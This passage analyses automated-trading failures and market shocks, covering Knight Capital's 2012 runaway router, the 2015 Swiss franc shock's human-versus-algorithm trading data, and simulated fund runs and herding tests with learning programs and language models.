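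This did no harm until something started Power Peg. In 2012 Knight wrote code to take part in a new New York Stock Exchange scheme for small investors' orders, due to begin on 1 August. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no setting that had once switched Power Peg on.

Knight began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) also attributes the missed server to an installation script that failed silently, but the SEC's findings mention only the technician.

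The gradual release probably could not have revealed the mistake, because no orders with the flag would arrive until the exchange's scheme began. When those orders arrived, seven servers handled them correctly and the eighth started Power Peg.

The router's long record gave no evidence about this fault. The router handled at least 1% of American trading in listed shares, but Knight had not used its Power Peg function for nine years. With no recent trials of that function, the rule of three gives no upper bound on its failure rate.

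### About $10 million a minute

The faulty code processed only 212 customer orders. From these, the router sent millions of small orders, which resulted in about 4 million trades, covering more than 397 million shares of 154 companies. Trades averaged nearly 1,500 a second, or seven a second for each customer order.

By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies by mistake. In the other 74 it had sold about $3.15 billion more than it owned, and would have to buy those shares back. The average loss was:

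$460 million / 45 minutes ≈ $10.2 million a minute

Knight lost money partly because its own trades moved prices. Heavy buying raises a stock's price, which tends to fall back once the buying stops. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading volume and the price moved by more than 10%.

The final loss was about 7% of the unwanted positions, which came to $6.65 billion. If the positions had grown at a steady pace and always cost 7% to unwind, an earlier stop would have had these results:

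| Time until the router stops | Unwanted positions | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | $2.5 million | $170,000 |
| 1 minute | $148 million | $10 million |
| 5 minutes | $739 million | $51 million |
| 45 minutes | $6.65 billion | $460 million |

The early losses would probably have been even smaller, because the fault began on one server and small positions are cheaper to unwind.

Knight needed emergency funding to survive and merged with a competitor, GETCO, in July 2013. Other investors fared better. In a statement quoted in CMS's *SEC: Statement on Knight Capital Group trading issue* (2012), Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, credited both the trading pauses for single shares that regulators had introduced after the flash crash and clearer rules about which trades exchanges could cancel. The campaign group Better Markets, citing the Wall Street Journal in *Please Tell the Regulators* (2012),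 reported that Knight wanted to cancel many of its trades but that the SEC held to the rules. This hurt Knight but spared other traders the uncertainty about cancellations that they had faced in 2010.

### Why nobody stopped it

From 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent a group of staff 97 e-mails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Some early orders for the exchange's new scheme had triggered the e-mails. Knight had not designed these messages as alarms, and staff did not generally read them when they arrived. Nobody acted on them before the opening or used them afterwards to find the fault.

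Several programs checked orders before they reached the router, but almost nothing checked the orders it sent out. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but it did not tell the router. A price limit blocked orders more than 9.5% away from the market price when the router received the customer's order, but it did not cover these 212 orders, which had arrived before the market opened.

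The unwanted shares went into a holding account with a limit of $2 million. At the average pace, the positions would have passed that limit in under a second. But Knight had not connected the account to any control that could block orders, so exceeding the limit did not stop the trading. Knight already had an automatic shutdown for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened. The account held shares from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the growing positions came from. Their monitoring screen did not display the limits or raise an alert, and its figures lagged when trading was heavy.

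Knight had no procedure for such an emergency. Its engineers looked for the fault while the router kept trading, and at one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Going back to the last working version is a common response when trouble follows an update. But the old version contained Power Peg, and incoming orders still carried the flag that started it, so the fault spread from the eighth server to the other seven.

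### What a clerk could have done

*When Finance Meets Physics* (2014) argues that when people handled every order, they would have caught such failures earlier. The argument is convincing for this fault. A clerk who had bought 1,000 shares for a customer would not buy them again thousands of times. Even at one order every five seconds, eight hours a day, a clerk would need nearly 700 working days to enter 4 million orders.

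Slow typing limits how often a person can repeat a mistake, but a single order of any size takes only a few seconds to enter. In December 2005 a clerk at Mizuho Securities in Tokyo meant to sell one share in the staffing company J-Com for 610,000 yen and instead offered 610,000 shares for 1 yen each. That was 41 times as many shares as existed, according to CBS News. The clerk's screen had shown a warning that the price was beyond the limit, according to Sumida's *MIZUHO Securities Co., Ltd. vs. Tōkyō Stock Exchange*.

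Mizuho tried to cancel, but the exchange's computers failed to process the request. The firm lost about 40.7 billion yen (roughly $336 million at the time) from one entry, The Japan Times (2006) reported. That is nearly three-quarters of Knight's loss. A court later made the exchange pay about 10.7 billion yen because it had not suspended trading promptly, according to The Japan Times' *TSE ¥11 billion fine to Mizuho upheld* (2013).

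Citigroup made a larger mistake in London on 2 May 2022 but lost less. A trader who wanted to sell $58 million of shares typed that figure into the quantity field instead of the value field, which created an order for $444 billion. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the FCA, a British financial regulator, the trader then got 711 warnings in a list that showed only 18 without scrolling, and overrode every one that could be overridden.

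Blocks that the trader could not override stopped $255 billion of the order. The other $189 billion went to an execution algorithm that spread its sales over the rest of the day, and further controls suspended most of its orders. Fourteen minutes after entering the order, the trader cancelled what remained. By then the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and Citigroup lost $48 million. Automation made this human error less costly because the program sold slowly and some of the firm's limits worked without anyone having to make a decision.

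### The market access rule

A rule meant to prevent runaway programs was already in force when Knight's router failed. The SEC adopted the market access rule in November 2010, partly because some brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name without any checks. In *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the SEC imagined a faulty algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody noticed for two minutes, less than a twentieth of the time Knight's failure lasted, it would send 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

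The rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires brokers to have controls that check each order before it reaches the market and reject it if it would exceed a preset capital limit, has an unreasonable price or size, or looks like a duplicate. Brokers must review their controls every year, and their chief executives must certify them.

All of these requirements applied by the end of November 2011, eight months before the failure. But the rule only describes what the controls must achieve, and each broker designs them, chooses its own limits and judges whether they are good enough. The firm's compliance staff listed its existing controls, confirmed that they worked as intended and concluded that Knight complied. They did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

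Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million when the market opened. The firm changed that desk's system and added an item to a checklist, but did not check whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. Waymo's repairs to its robotaxis in 2026 were similarly narrow.

In October 2013 the SEC censured Knight, fined it $12 million and required it to hire an independent consultant. This was the first case under its market access rule, according to the SEC (2013). The SEC penalised the missing controls rather than the programming mistake. Its main findings were that Knight had no check on orders as they left the router, no firm-wide capital limit that could block them, and no procedures for installing code and handling emergencies. It also faulted the firm's reviews, its written description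 of its controls and its chief executive's certificate. Knight had also broken short-selling rules, because the router sold shares the firm neither owned nor had arranged to borrow.

Knight lost the amount of the fine in about 70 seconds, so the fine added little to the firm's reasons for avoiding another such failure. It may have mattered more to other brokers. They learned from the case that the SEC applies the rule's general duty to manage risk to unused code and software installation, though the rule's text mentions neither.

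In April 2023 the SEC proposed extending Regulation SCI, a separate set of rules for the computer systems of exchanges and similar institutions, to more of the firms that trade on them. It withdrew the proposal in June 2025, according to LexBlog's *SEC Formally Withdraws Various Proposed Rules* (2025).

### Limits and kill switches

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws four remedies from the case: check every server after an installation, delete unused code, sort alerts properly, and revert to the earlier version automatically when something goes wrong. The first two would have prevented this failure. Reverting automatically could have made it worse, as happened when Knight's engineers reverted the code by hand. Reverting would have been safe only if Knight had also stopped the flagged orders.

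None of the four limits what a faulty program can do. Such a limit is more valuable because it works even when nobody has foreseen the fault. The SEC suggested comparing the orders that leave the router with those that enter it. If a customer orders 1,000 shares, the router should never buy 1,100 for that customer, whatever the market is doing. Such a check would have stopped Power Peg almost at once.

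A capital limit for the whole firm is harder to set, because it has to leave room for the busiest legitimate day. Citigroup had raised one of its controls when markets became volatile early in the Covid pandemic, and had never reviewed whether the new level was still effective. FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026* reports that FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American brokers, still finds firms with unreasonable limits.

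A kill switch immediately cuts a program off from the market. Nuclear power stations have an equivalent protection system that can override everything else and shut the reactor down. Bloomfield and Wetherilt (2012), in *Computer trading and systemic risk*, note that nuclear engineers set targets both for how often such a system may fail when needed and for how often it may act without cause. Financial markets had no formal way to state how much to trust their controls.

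A needless shutdown costs far less than Knight's delay did. Suppose a false alarm costs a firm $1 million in lost business, a real fault costs $10 million a minute, and engineers need ten minutes to tell which it is. Waiting for them risks $100 million, so the firm should disconnect the program first whenever the chance of a real fault is above 1%. Knight's staff could see positions piling up for no known reason, so the chance was far higher than that. Disconnecting a router is also safer than stopping a robotaxi in a traffic lane. Once the router stops buying, the firm still has to sell the shares it holds, but it can do so slowly.

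## The Swiss franc, January 2015: algorithms and people in the same shock

On the morning of 15 January 2015, the Swiss National Bank, the country's central bank, stopped capping the Swiss franc against the euro. The franc rose by more than 30% within minutes. Knight Capital's losses in 2012 came from one faulty program, but this shock reached every currency trader, human or automated, at the same moment. A large trading platform recorded which trades came from people and which from programs, so the day offers the best direct comparison of how the two trade in a rare event.

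Most of the figures come from *Judgment Day* (Breedon, Chen and colleagues, 2019), a study by four economists, one of them at the Bank of England.

### The end of the cap

From September 2011, the Swiss National Bank refused to let the euro fall below 1.20 francs. It feared that a stronger franc would damage the Swiss economy, so it promised to buy unlimited amounts of foreign currency. The promise was believable because the bank could create the francs it needed to pay for these purchases. Its governor repeated the promise on 18 December 2014, and on 12 January another board member called the limit the cornerstone of the bank's policy. Three days later, the bank abandoned the limit in an unscheduled press release.

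| Time (GMT) | Event |
|---|---|
| Until 9:29:45 | Offers to buy more than €450 million, probably the central bank's, keep the euro at 1.20 francs |
| 9:29:45 | These offers disappear |
| 9:30:00 | The central bank announces the end of the cap |
| 9:30:44 | The euro falls below 1.20 francs |
| 9:31 | For a few seconds at a time, nobody offers to buy euros at any price |
| 9:31 to 9:36 | Bank programs make several trades at extreme prices |
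| 9:53 | Offers to buy about €4 billion appear, again probably the central bank's |
| 10:52 | These offers disappear, and smaller ones come and go |

For 44 seconds after the announcement, neither people nor programs moved the price much. Breedon and colleagues take this as a sign of surprise. Two of the studies they cite found that option prices implied a low chance that the cap would be removed, though a third study put the chance near 50%.

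Economists call such an event a natural experiment, because an outside decision changed conditions for everyone at a known time. In the 2010 flash crash, by contrast, trading itself produced much of the shock, and Kirilenko and colleagues had to infer from trading patterns which accounts belonged to high-frequency traders. The franc experiment still has no control group, since nobody can observe the same morning with only people trading.

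### Three kinds of trader

The records come from EBS, the main electronic platform for trading francs. EBS recorded whether each order came from a keyboard or a computer connection, and whether the computer orders came from banks or other firms.

The bank programs mostly make trades that other people's actions require. EBS estimates that about 30% of the bank programs' trading comes from simple programs that collect customers' orders and pass them on. Others adjust a bank's protection against losses or close the positions of customers who have run out of money. The non-bank programs trade for the profit of the firms that own them, such as hedge funds and high-frequency traders.

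Breedon and colleagues had data on every trade between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. from 5 to 23 January, timed to the millisecond. They compared 15 January with the eight trading days before it and the six after it. They left out five trades at 0.0015 francs per euro, each for the platform's minimum of €1 million, which EBS confirmed were mistakes.

EBS also had rules that limited its fastest users. An offer had to stay open for at least a quarter of a second, and the platform shuffled orders that arrived within a few milliseconds of one another. The results might differ on an exchange without such rules.

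### Who supplied liquidity and who took it

In every trade on the platform, one side provides liquidity by posting an offer and the other takes liquidity by accepting it. Breedon and colleagues calculated each group's net liquidity provision, which is its share of the volume as provider minus its share as taker.

Suppose traders exchange €100 million. People post the offers behind €60 million of this and accept offers for €25 million, so their net provision is 60% − 25%, or +35 percentage points. Programs post the offers behind the other €40 million and accept offers for €75 million, so their net provision is −35 percentage points. The figures for all groups always add up to zero.

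In the first 23 minutes after the announcement, people provided 51% of the liquidity in euro-franc trades and took 21%, while bank programs provided 40% and took 55%. Breedon and colleagues attribute over 79% of the franc's rise in that period to trades that bank programs started.

| Period | People | Bank programs | Non-bank programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 14 January | +19.4 | +12.1 | −31.5 |
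| First 23 minutes | +30.5 | −14.6 | −15.9 |
| All of 15 January | +33.5 | −1.6 | −31.9 |
| 16 to 23 January | +28.6 | +12.0 | −40.6 |

The figure of −15.9 follows from the other two in its row. It means non-bank programs took slightly more liquidity, on balance, than bank programs did, although Breedon and colleagues call the bank programs the largest net takers. But non-bank programs normally take far more than they provide, and their balance in those minutes was less negative than usual. Bank programs switched from providing liquidity to taking it, a swing of almost 27 points, and account for the whole deterioration.

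People were also buying euros, on balance, while programs were buying francs. People therefore traded against the movement and programs traded with it.

These are shares of the trades that took place, so they do not show how many people stopped trading. Direct trading between dealers, outside the EBS platform, largely disappeared that morning. Cielinska, Joseph and colleagues (2017) found in *Gauging market dynamics using trade repository data* that trading in franc options practically halted. There may not have been many people still trading on EBS.

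### Price, volatility and information

Providing liquidity helps less if the price is bad. Breedon and colleagues measured the effective spread, the gap between the price of a trade and the midpoint of the best buying and selling prices just before it. Before the shock, the median gap was about €21 on a €1 million trade, whoever had posted the offer. On 15 January it rose for all offers, but least for those posted by people.

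They also measured how much each group added to volatility. They took the percentage change in price from each trade to the next, squared it, and credited it to the group that had started the trade. If *r* is the change in price, a group's share is:

(sum of *r*² for the group's trades) / (sum of *r*² for all trades)

Squaring gives large changes much more weight, so a single change of 10% counts as much as a hundred changes of 1%.

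Volatility can be useful if prices are moving to a new, well-founded level. Breedon and colleagues therefore used a statistical model to estimate how much of the lasting change in price came from each group's orders and how much came from public information. A trade at an extreme price adds a lot to volatility but almost nothing to the lasting change if other trades reverse the price move within seconds.

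| Measure | People | Bank programs | Non-bank programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median gap on €1 million, before | €21 | €21 | €21 |
| Median gap on €1 million, 15 January | €92 | €122 | €191 |
| Share of volatility, before | 17.4% | 45.0% | 37.6% |
| Share of volatility, 15 January | 1.0% | 90.7% | 8.3% |
| Share of lasting price change, before | 4.4% | 0.3% | 31.5% |
| Share of lasting price change, 15 January | 69.2% | 18.1% | 0.9% |

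Bank programs started the trades behind nine-tenths of the volatility but less than a fifth of the lasting change in the exchange rate, so most of the movement they added was noise. People's orders carried little information on ordinary days but most of it during the shock.

The volatility figure probably overstates the programs' responsibility. When the order book is nearly empty, whoever trades next moves the price a long way, and the method attributes the move to that trader rather than to those who withdrew their offers. Breedon and colleagues repeated the calculation with a measure that reduces the effect of isolated jumps, and the bank programs' share stayed at 91%. But this measure multiplies each price change by the one before it, so it still counts a jump to an extreme price if the next trade returns to a normal one, because both changes are large.

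The contrast is also weaker in dollar-franc trading, where bank programs started 34% of the volatility and non-bank programs' orders explained 37% of the lasting change in price, about twice as much as people's orders did.

Programs also normally keep the three exchange rates between euros, francs and dollars consistent. If someone can turn €100 into francs, the francs into dollars and the dollars back into €101, a program will usually make those trades, which closes the gap. On 15 January, such opportunities appeared over 200 times as often as before, and the average profit rose from 0.1% to 1.8%. In the following days they were still about ten times as common as before the shock, and none of the three groups significantly increased its trading in response.

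### Why the programs may have behaved differently

The study measures what the programs did and leaves the reasons to future research. The programs' designers may have tuned them to normal conditions. For more than three years the euro had hardly fallen below 1.20 francs, so a program that learned the usual size of price changes from recent data would have had no example of a fall like this one. Its estimate of the risk would then have been useless, and it might have stopped trading or offered only very poor prices.

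The programs may also have shared weaknesses. In a post for Bank Underground, a blog by Bank of England staff, Breedon, Chen and colleagues suggest that the programs responded in similar ways, which left the market without its usual variety of strategies. Market makers' similar rules for pausing had much the same effect in the flash crash.

Automatic hedging probably mattered a great deal. Before the shock, banks had sold options that protected companies against a rise in the franc. Suppose an option lets an exporter sell €100 million to a bank at 1.20 francs per euro. While the euro seems safe at 1.20, the bank might sell €20 million as a hedge. If the euro falls and the exporter looks likely to use the option, the bank might need to raise that hedge to €80 million, so its program sells another €60 million. Those sales push the euro down further, which means the bank has to hedge more.

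From records of option contracts, Breedon and colleagues estimated that the ten largest dealers would need to trade about €4.5 billion to hedge each 1% move in the exchange rate. That is ten times the €450 million of offers visible before the announcement, so hedging even the first 1% would have overwhelmed the order book. The estimate cannot be multiplied by 30 for a 30% move, because a bank has little left to hedge once an option is almost certain to be used.

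Forced sales work in a similar way. Currency brokers' programs close the losing positions of customers who trade with borrowed money, as cryptocurrency exchanges' programs did in October 2025. In January 2015, there were no buyers for euros near 1.20 francs, so the programs could close positions only at much worse prices, and the brokers had to cover the losses their customers couldn't pay. IG and Saxo Bank lost large sums, according to LeapRate's *Algo traders worsened the Swiss Franc crisis of January 15, 2015*.

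A human dealer who thought the euro was worth far more than 0.90 francs could use discretion to buy it at that price and wait, even though no recent data supported the decision. Human dealers can also often hold larger positions than a program's limits allow. Buying was risky because nobody knew whether the central bank would intervene again, but the euro regained much of its loss within the hour.

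### How far the comparison holds

The study's largest weakness is that it separates people from programs by whether an order came from a keyboard or a computer connection, which doesn't always show whether a person decided to trade. If a frightened company treasurer clicks "sell" on a bank's website, a bank program can send the order to EBS, which then records it as automated trading. The "people" in the study were mostly professional dealers at banks, so their calm is little evidence of how the banks' customers behaved.

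The programs and the people also had different jobs. A program that hedges options or closes a bankrupt customer's position has to trade at once, at almost any price. A person with the same instructions would have done much the same, but more slowly. To isolate the effect of automation, researchers would need to compare people and programs that had to make the same trades, but the EBS records do not show why anyone traded.

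The central bank is another complication, because it probably traded by keyboard and so was counted as a person. Breedon and colleagues estimate that its purchases on the day came to at most 29% of turnover on EBS, and that only about 7% went through visible offers. They then removed every trade that looked like the central bank's, which meant that a person had posted the offer to buy, the offers came to at least €20 million, and the price ended in 00 or 50, as the bank's prices often had in the past.

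Without these trades, people's net provision still rose significantly, from +19.3 to +30.4. Bank programs' net provision still fell, from +12.3 to +3.1, but no longer by a statistically significant amount. The evidence that people helped is therefore stronger than the evidence that bank programs withdrew, at least over the whole day.

The first 23 minutes are a better test, because it is widely accepted that the central bank was not trading then. People's net provision was +30.5 in those minutes and bank programs started 92% of the volatility, so the central bank's purchases cannot explain the pattern. Its later purchases may even have hidden some of the programs' effect. Market participants told the researchers that the central bank also traded by telephone and helped dealers hedge their options, which would have left the programs with less hedging to do.

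High-frequency traders, who are often blamed for crashes, did less harm than the bank programs. Non-bank programs, which include theirs, started only 8% of the volatility and did not drive the franc up. But they offered the worst prices, and their orders almost stopped contributing to the lasting change in price, so they did little to establish the franc's new value.

The claims in Breedon, Chen and colleagues' paper became more cautious between 2018 and 2023. The abstract of the first version, *Judgement Day* (2018), said that programs withdrew liquidity and added noise, while people did the opposite. It also reported no evidence that programs had spread the trouble to other currencies. The 2019 abstract singled out the bank programs. The abstract of the journal version, *Judgment day* (Breedon, Chen and colleagues, 2023), refers only to algorithmic trading "broadly defined", which it says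 "appears" to have contributed.

The 2023 abstract also emphasises an explanation that the 2019 version had suggested. The central bank steadied the market more by signalling than by trading, and people may have helped because they could interpret the signals most easily. This fits the €4 billion of offers that appeared at 9:53. Other traders could see these offers but accepted very few, because the bank kept changing the prices. A dealer would have recognised at once who was behind them. But signals cannot explain why people provided so much liquidity in the 23 minutes before the offers appeared, unless dealers already expected the bank to return.

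### Single shares and many shares at once

Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues (2018), in *High frequency trading and extreme price movements*, found that high-frequency traders in the American share market absorb other traders' orders when one share makes an extreme move, but add to the pressure on prices when several shares do so together.

*Three Essays on Liquidity in Modern Markets* (Sokolov, 2017), a thesis by one of the co-authors, includes the study and gives its details. The study covers 26 high-frequency firms and the 40 largest shares in a set of Nasdaq records for 2008 and 2009. The researchers divided the two years into ten-second intervals and selected the 0.1% with the largest price changes, after allowing for market-wide movements. This gave them 45,200 extreme moves, averaging about half a per cent.

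When only one stock's price moved, the fast traders as a group traded a net 1,296 shares against the movement. When two or more stocks moved in the same ten seconds, they traded a net 549 shares per stock in the direction of the movement. These simultaneous moves made up 57% of the total, but the average over all moves was still 243 shares against the movement. That average alone would wrongly suggest that fast traders also steady the market when several stocks move together.

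The likely reason is that firms limit their risk. A firm that buys one falling share can lose only so much, but if it buys ten at once, its losses add up. Sokolov estimated how much the firms could lose together in the next ten seconds if prices moved sharply against them. The estimate was $936 when one share made an extreme move and over $5,000 when more than ten did. These sums are small for such firms, but they cover only 40 shares on one exchange. The records do not show what each firm held, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

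The franc shock resembles the simultaneous case, because every exchange rate that involved the franc moved together. But the comparison is limited, because a change of half a per cent in the Nasdaq records is tiny beside the franc's 30%. Those records also separate high-frequency traders only from everyone else, a group that includes slower programs as well as people.

Desagre, Laly and colleagues (2019) dispute the result even for short crashes. They examined 74 Nasdaq shares from 2008 to 2010 and found that high-frequency traders significantly worsened extreme price moves lasting 1.5 seconds, while other traders helped prices recover. A ten-second interval might hide such behavior, but the conflict remains because Sokolov also followed the fast traders second by second and found no sign that they helped at first and then joined the movement.

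### Sterling in 2016, when people left too

On 7 October 2016, the pound lost about 9% against the dollar in early Asian trading, then quickly recovered most of the loss. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, attributed the fall to a combination of factors, including the time of day, option hedging and automatic stop-loss orders (*Report on sterling "flash event" released by the Markets Committee*, 2017). Hedging appears in both currency crashes, which supports the idea that it mattered in the franc's.

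People did not steady the pound, however. *Market Functioning* (Salmon, 2017), a speech by the Bank of England's head of markets, says that both human and automated traders withdrew liquidity when prices became unexpectedly volatile. It was around midnight in London, and Bank Underground's *The 2016 Sterling Flash Episode* (2018) suggests that some firms had staff on duty with lower risk limits and less appetite for risk. An automatic pause in sterling futures may have made matters worse, because some market makers used futures prices to set their own.

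The franc shock came at 9:30 on a weekday morning in London, when senior dealers were at their desks, and this timing may explain much of the difference between the two crashes. Discretion helps only if the person on duty is allowed to take a large risk. A junior dealer with a low risk limit is in much the same position as a program with a low limit.

The sterling crash does support the finding about banks. Investment banks and other dealers amplified it by withdrawing from the market, according to the FCA's *New data sheds light on sterling flash crash*. In a large sample of brief crashes and jumps in British shares, the FCA similarly found that large investment banks traded aggressively in the direction of the movement, while high-frequency traders traded against it, at least at the start. The firms that drove the movements mainly trade for clients, according to The DESK's *FCA says HFT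 firms exacerbate and profit from flash crashes*. As that headline suggests, the high-frequency traders did not keep dampening the movements.

Another currency crash happened in January 2019, when the yen rose more than 3% against the dollar in eight minutes. It was about 22:40 in London, when again few senior dealers in Europe would have been at work.

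## Learning programs and language models in simulated market panics

The program that sold E-Minis in the 2010 flash crash followed a rule that a person had chosen. Other programs find their own rule by trial and error, and a large language model can reason about each trade in words. Itay Goldstein (2026) points out in *AI Trading in Financial Markets* that no available data show which traders use which algorithms, so researchers can learn little from market records about how such programs behave in a crash. Researchers have therefore turned to small simulated markets.

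### Thirty investors and one fund

In *Ex Machina*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) simulated a run on a mutual fund with 50 investors, each holding one share. Thirty of them can either redeem (take their money out now) or stay. Those who redeem get 1, and those who stay get a later payoff that depends on the strength of the fund's investments and on how many others have redeemed.

Redemptions hurt those who stay because the fund has to sell assets quickly at a poor price. To pay out 1, it must sell assets worth 1.25. If *W* investors redeem, each investor who stays gets:

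(50 − 1.25*W*) / (50 − *W*) × 2*θ*

Here *θ* is the strength of the investments, from 0 to 1. Suppose *θ* is 0.7 and 20 investors redeem. The fund sells 25 of its 50 units of assets, leaving 25 for the 30 investors who stayed, or 0.83 each. Each remaining share then grows by a factor of 1.4, reaching 1.17.

| Others who redeem | Payoff from staying, *θ* = 0.45 | *θ* = 0.55 | *θ* = 0.70 | *θ* = 0.85 |
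|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.40 | 1.70 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 1.03 | 1.31 | 1.59 |
| 20 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 1.17 | 1.42 |
| 29 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 1.11 |

Whatever the other investors do, redeeming pays more if *θ* is below 0.5, and staying pays more if it is above about 0.76. In between, the best choice depends on how many others redeem. At 0.7, for example, staying is better unless at least 27 of the other 29 redeem. A run in this range is a panic, because each investor has a good reason to redeem only if enough others do.

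### How a few defaults lead every program to withdraw

Some of the simulated investors used Q-learning, a simple form of trial and error. For each level of *θ*, the program keeps an estimate of what redeeming is worth and another of what staying is worth. After each round, it updates the estimate for the action it took:

new estimate = 0.9 × old estimate + 0.1 × latest payoff

The program usually takes the action with the higher estimate, but sometimes it picks one at random to learn more. These random choices become rarer during training and make up less than 1% by the end of the 500,000 rounds.

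With the payoffs in the table, the programs did fairly well. They all redeemed when *θ* was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was higher. That cutoff is the best one for an investor who assumes that each of the others tosses a coin to decide whether to redeem.

Anand and colleagues then added the risk of default. *θ* became the probability that the investments succeed, and if they fail, those who stayed get nothing. At *θ* = 0.8, with everybody staying, an investor gets 2 in 80% of rounds and 0 in the rest, instead of 1.6 every time. The average is the same, so an investor who cares only about the average should act as before. But the Q-learning programs now redeemed at values of *θ* up to about 0.85, where staying is better even if everyone else leaves.

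Each default cuts the estimate for staying by a tenth, so five in a row reduce it from 1.6 to 1.44, 1.30, 1.17, 1.05 and finally 0.94. Redeeming is worth exactly 1, so the program then switches to redeeming. The estimate for staying remains at 0.94, because only another decision to stay can change it. An estimate that is too high corrects itself, because the program keeps staying and later defaults bring the estimate down, but one that is too low can last indefinitely.

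This is called the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. The chance of an unlucky streak long enough to cause it falls steeply as the fund gets stronger:

| *θ* | Average payoff if all stay | Defaults in a row that bring the estimate below 1 | Chance of that streak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1.40 | 4 | 1 in 123 |
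| 0.80 | 1.60 | 5 | 1 in 3,125 |
| 0.90 | 1.80 | 6 | 1 in 1 million |
| 0.95 | 1.90 | 7 | 1 in 1.3 billion |

These figures understate the danger, because defaults with a few successes between them can also bring the estimate below 1. But they help explain why the programs withdrew from fairly sound funds and not from the strongest. Each level of *θ* comes up thousands of times in training, so a 1-in-3,125 streak is likely to happen.

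All the programs learn to redeem because a default hits everyone who stayed in that round. Their redemptions then reduce the payoff from staying, which partly justifies what they learned. At *θ* = 0.8, staying while the other 29 redeem pays only 1.05 on average. If a program randomly tries staying again, two successes in a row raise its estimate of the payoff from 0.94 to 1.01, but the next default lowers it to 0.91.

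In training at *θ* = 0.8, the programs first learned to stay and later drifted back to redeeming. Giving each new payoff less weight delayed the drift, but making defaults less severe helped more. When investors recovered 0.75 after a default, with the average payoff unchanged, the programs no longer redeemed where staying was always better.

Programs that never stopped making random choices would also correct their mistakes, but Anand and colleagues consider this unrealistic because experiments cost money. A designer could instead give every past payoff equal weight, so that a bad streak gradually mattered less. But such a program would react slowly if the fund really became weaker.

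### Why identical language models disagree

The other simulated investors were 30 separate copies of R1, a language model from DeepSeek. Each received the same description of the fund and its payoffs. Default risk hardly affected their choices, because they calculated the average payoff. They all redeemed when *θ* was below 0.5 and all stayed when it was above 0.76.

At values of *θ* in between, some copies redeemed and others stayed, even though the researchers had set the model to vary its answers as little as possible. At *θ* = 0.55, the copies correctly worked out that redeeming pays more if at least 14 others redeem, but the instructions gave them no basis for predicting how many would. Some copies reasoned that everyone would see the benefit of staying, and stayed. Others assumed that each investor was equally likely to do either, or planned for the worst case, and redeemed. If 15 investors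 redeem at this level, those who stay get 0.98, slightly less than if they had redeemed.

The researchers then gave each copy its own estimate of *θ*, which could be wrong by up to 0.05. The copies now all reasoned that investors with estimates below some cutoff would redeem. The full paper reports that at *θ* = 0.55, 16 copies redeemed and 14 stayed, because they applied the same rule to different estimates. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), the researchers' summary for the European Central Bank's research bulletin, overstates this result by saying that such estimates lead the models to take the same action.

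Anand and colleagues used another language model to extract these predictions from the copies' written reasoning. Markus Brunnermeier warns in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (2026) that such reasoning is only another output of the model and may not show what caused the decision. Wagner and colleagues found that driving models' planned paths often departed from their written reasoning. In the fund experiment, however, the predictions closely matched the choices.

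The researchers attribute the contrast between the two kinds of investor to how each is designed. That is only part of the explanation, because the language models were given the payoff formula, whereas the Q-learning programs had to infer everything from their own gains and losses. A language model that had to judge a fund from a short record of defaults might also redeem too early. The wording of the instructions mattered too, since fewer copies redeemed when the researchers removed all mention of funds and investors but kept the same payoffs.

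### A herding experiment with people and models

Herding means ignoring your own information to follow other traders. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2026), Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee tested language models for herding by repeating an experiment first run on 32 finance professionals in London.

The traders buy and sell an asset that will turn out to be worth either 0 or 100. The price starts at 50 and moves after each trade. Each trader can see all earlier trades and gets a private signal, white for up or blue for down, that is right 70% of the time. Before seeing the signal, traders must say what they would do for each colour. A trader who would buy on white and sell on blue is using the signal, while one who would buy on either colour after a run of purchases is herding.

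In the basic version, the price fully reflects earlier trades, so following the signal is always best. In the second version, there is only a 15% chance that any news exists. Traders with a signal know that there is news, but the market maker who sets the price does not, so he adjusts it too slowly. After several purchases, the asset can be a bargain even for a trader with a bad signal, so herding is sometimes profitable.

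| Share of decisions | People, basic | Models, basic | People, uncertain news | Models, uncertain news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow either signal | 45.7% | 61.0% | 50.9% | 97.4% |
| Follow one signal, otherwise do nothing | 19.6% | 29.5% | 20.1% | 2.6% |
| Follow the crowd whatever the signal | 4.9% | 0% | 6.2% | 0% |
| Go against the crowd whatever the signal | 8.9% | 9.4% | 2.4% | 0% |
| Same trade on both signals, no majority to follow | 5.2% | 0% | 3.4% | 0% |
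| Never trade | 12.3% | 0.1% | 16.5% | 0% |
| Do the opposite of the signal | 3.4% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |

The figures for language models are averages over four models that differed widely. In the basic version, Llama 3 followed either signal in 98% of decisions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 37%.

The models herded less than people, who herded in only about one decision in twenty. Hansen and Lee estimated that share by simulation because the original study did not report it directly. The larger difference is that people refused to trade on either signal in 12% to 17% of decisions, which the models almost never did.

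The models also avoided herding partly by mistake. In one round with uncertain news, the earlier traders had bought four times and sold once, and the price was 62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet valued the asset at 70 with a white signal and 30 with a blue one. Those values were right for the signal alone, but given the earlier trades they should have been 96 and 83, so buying was right in both cases.

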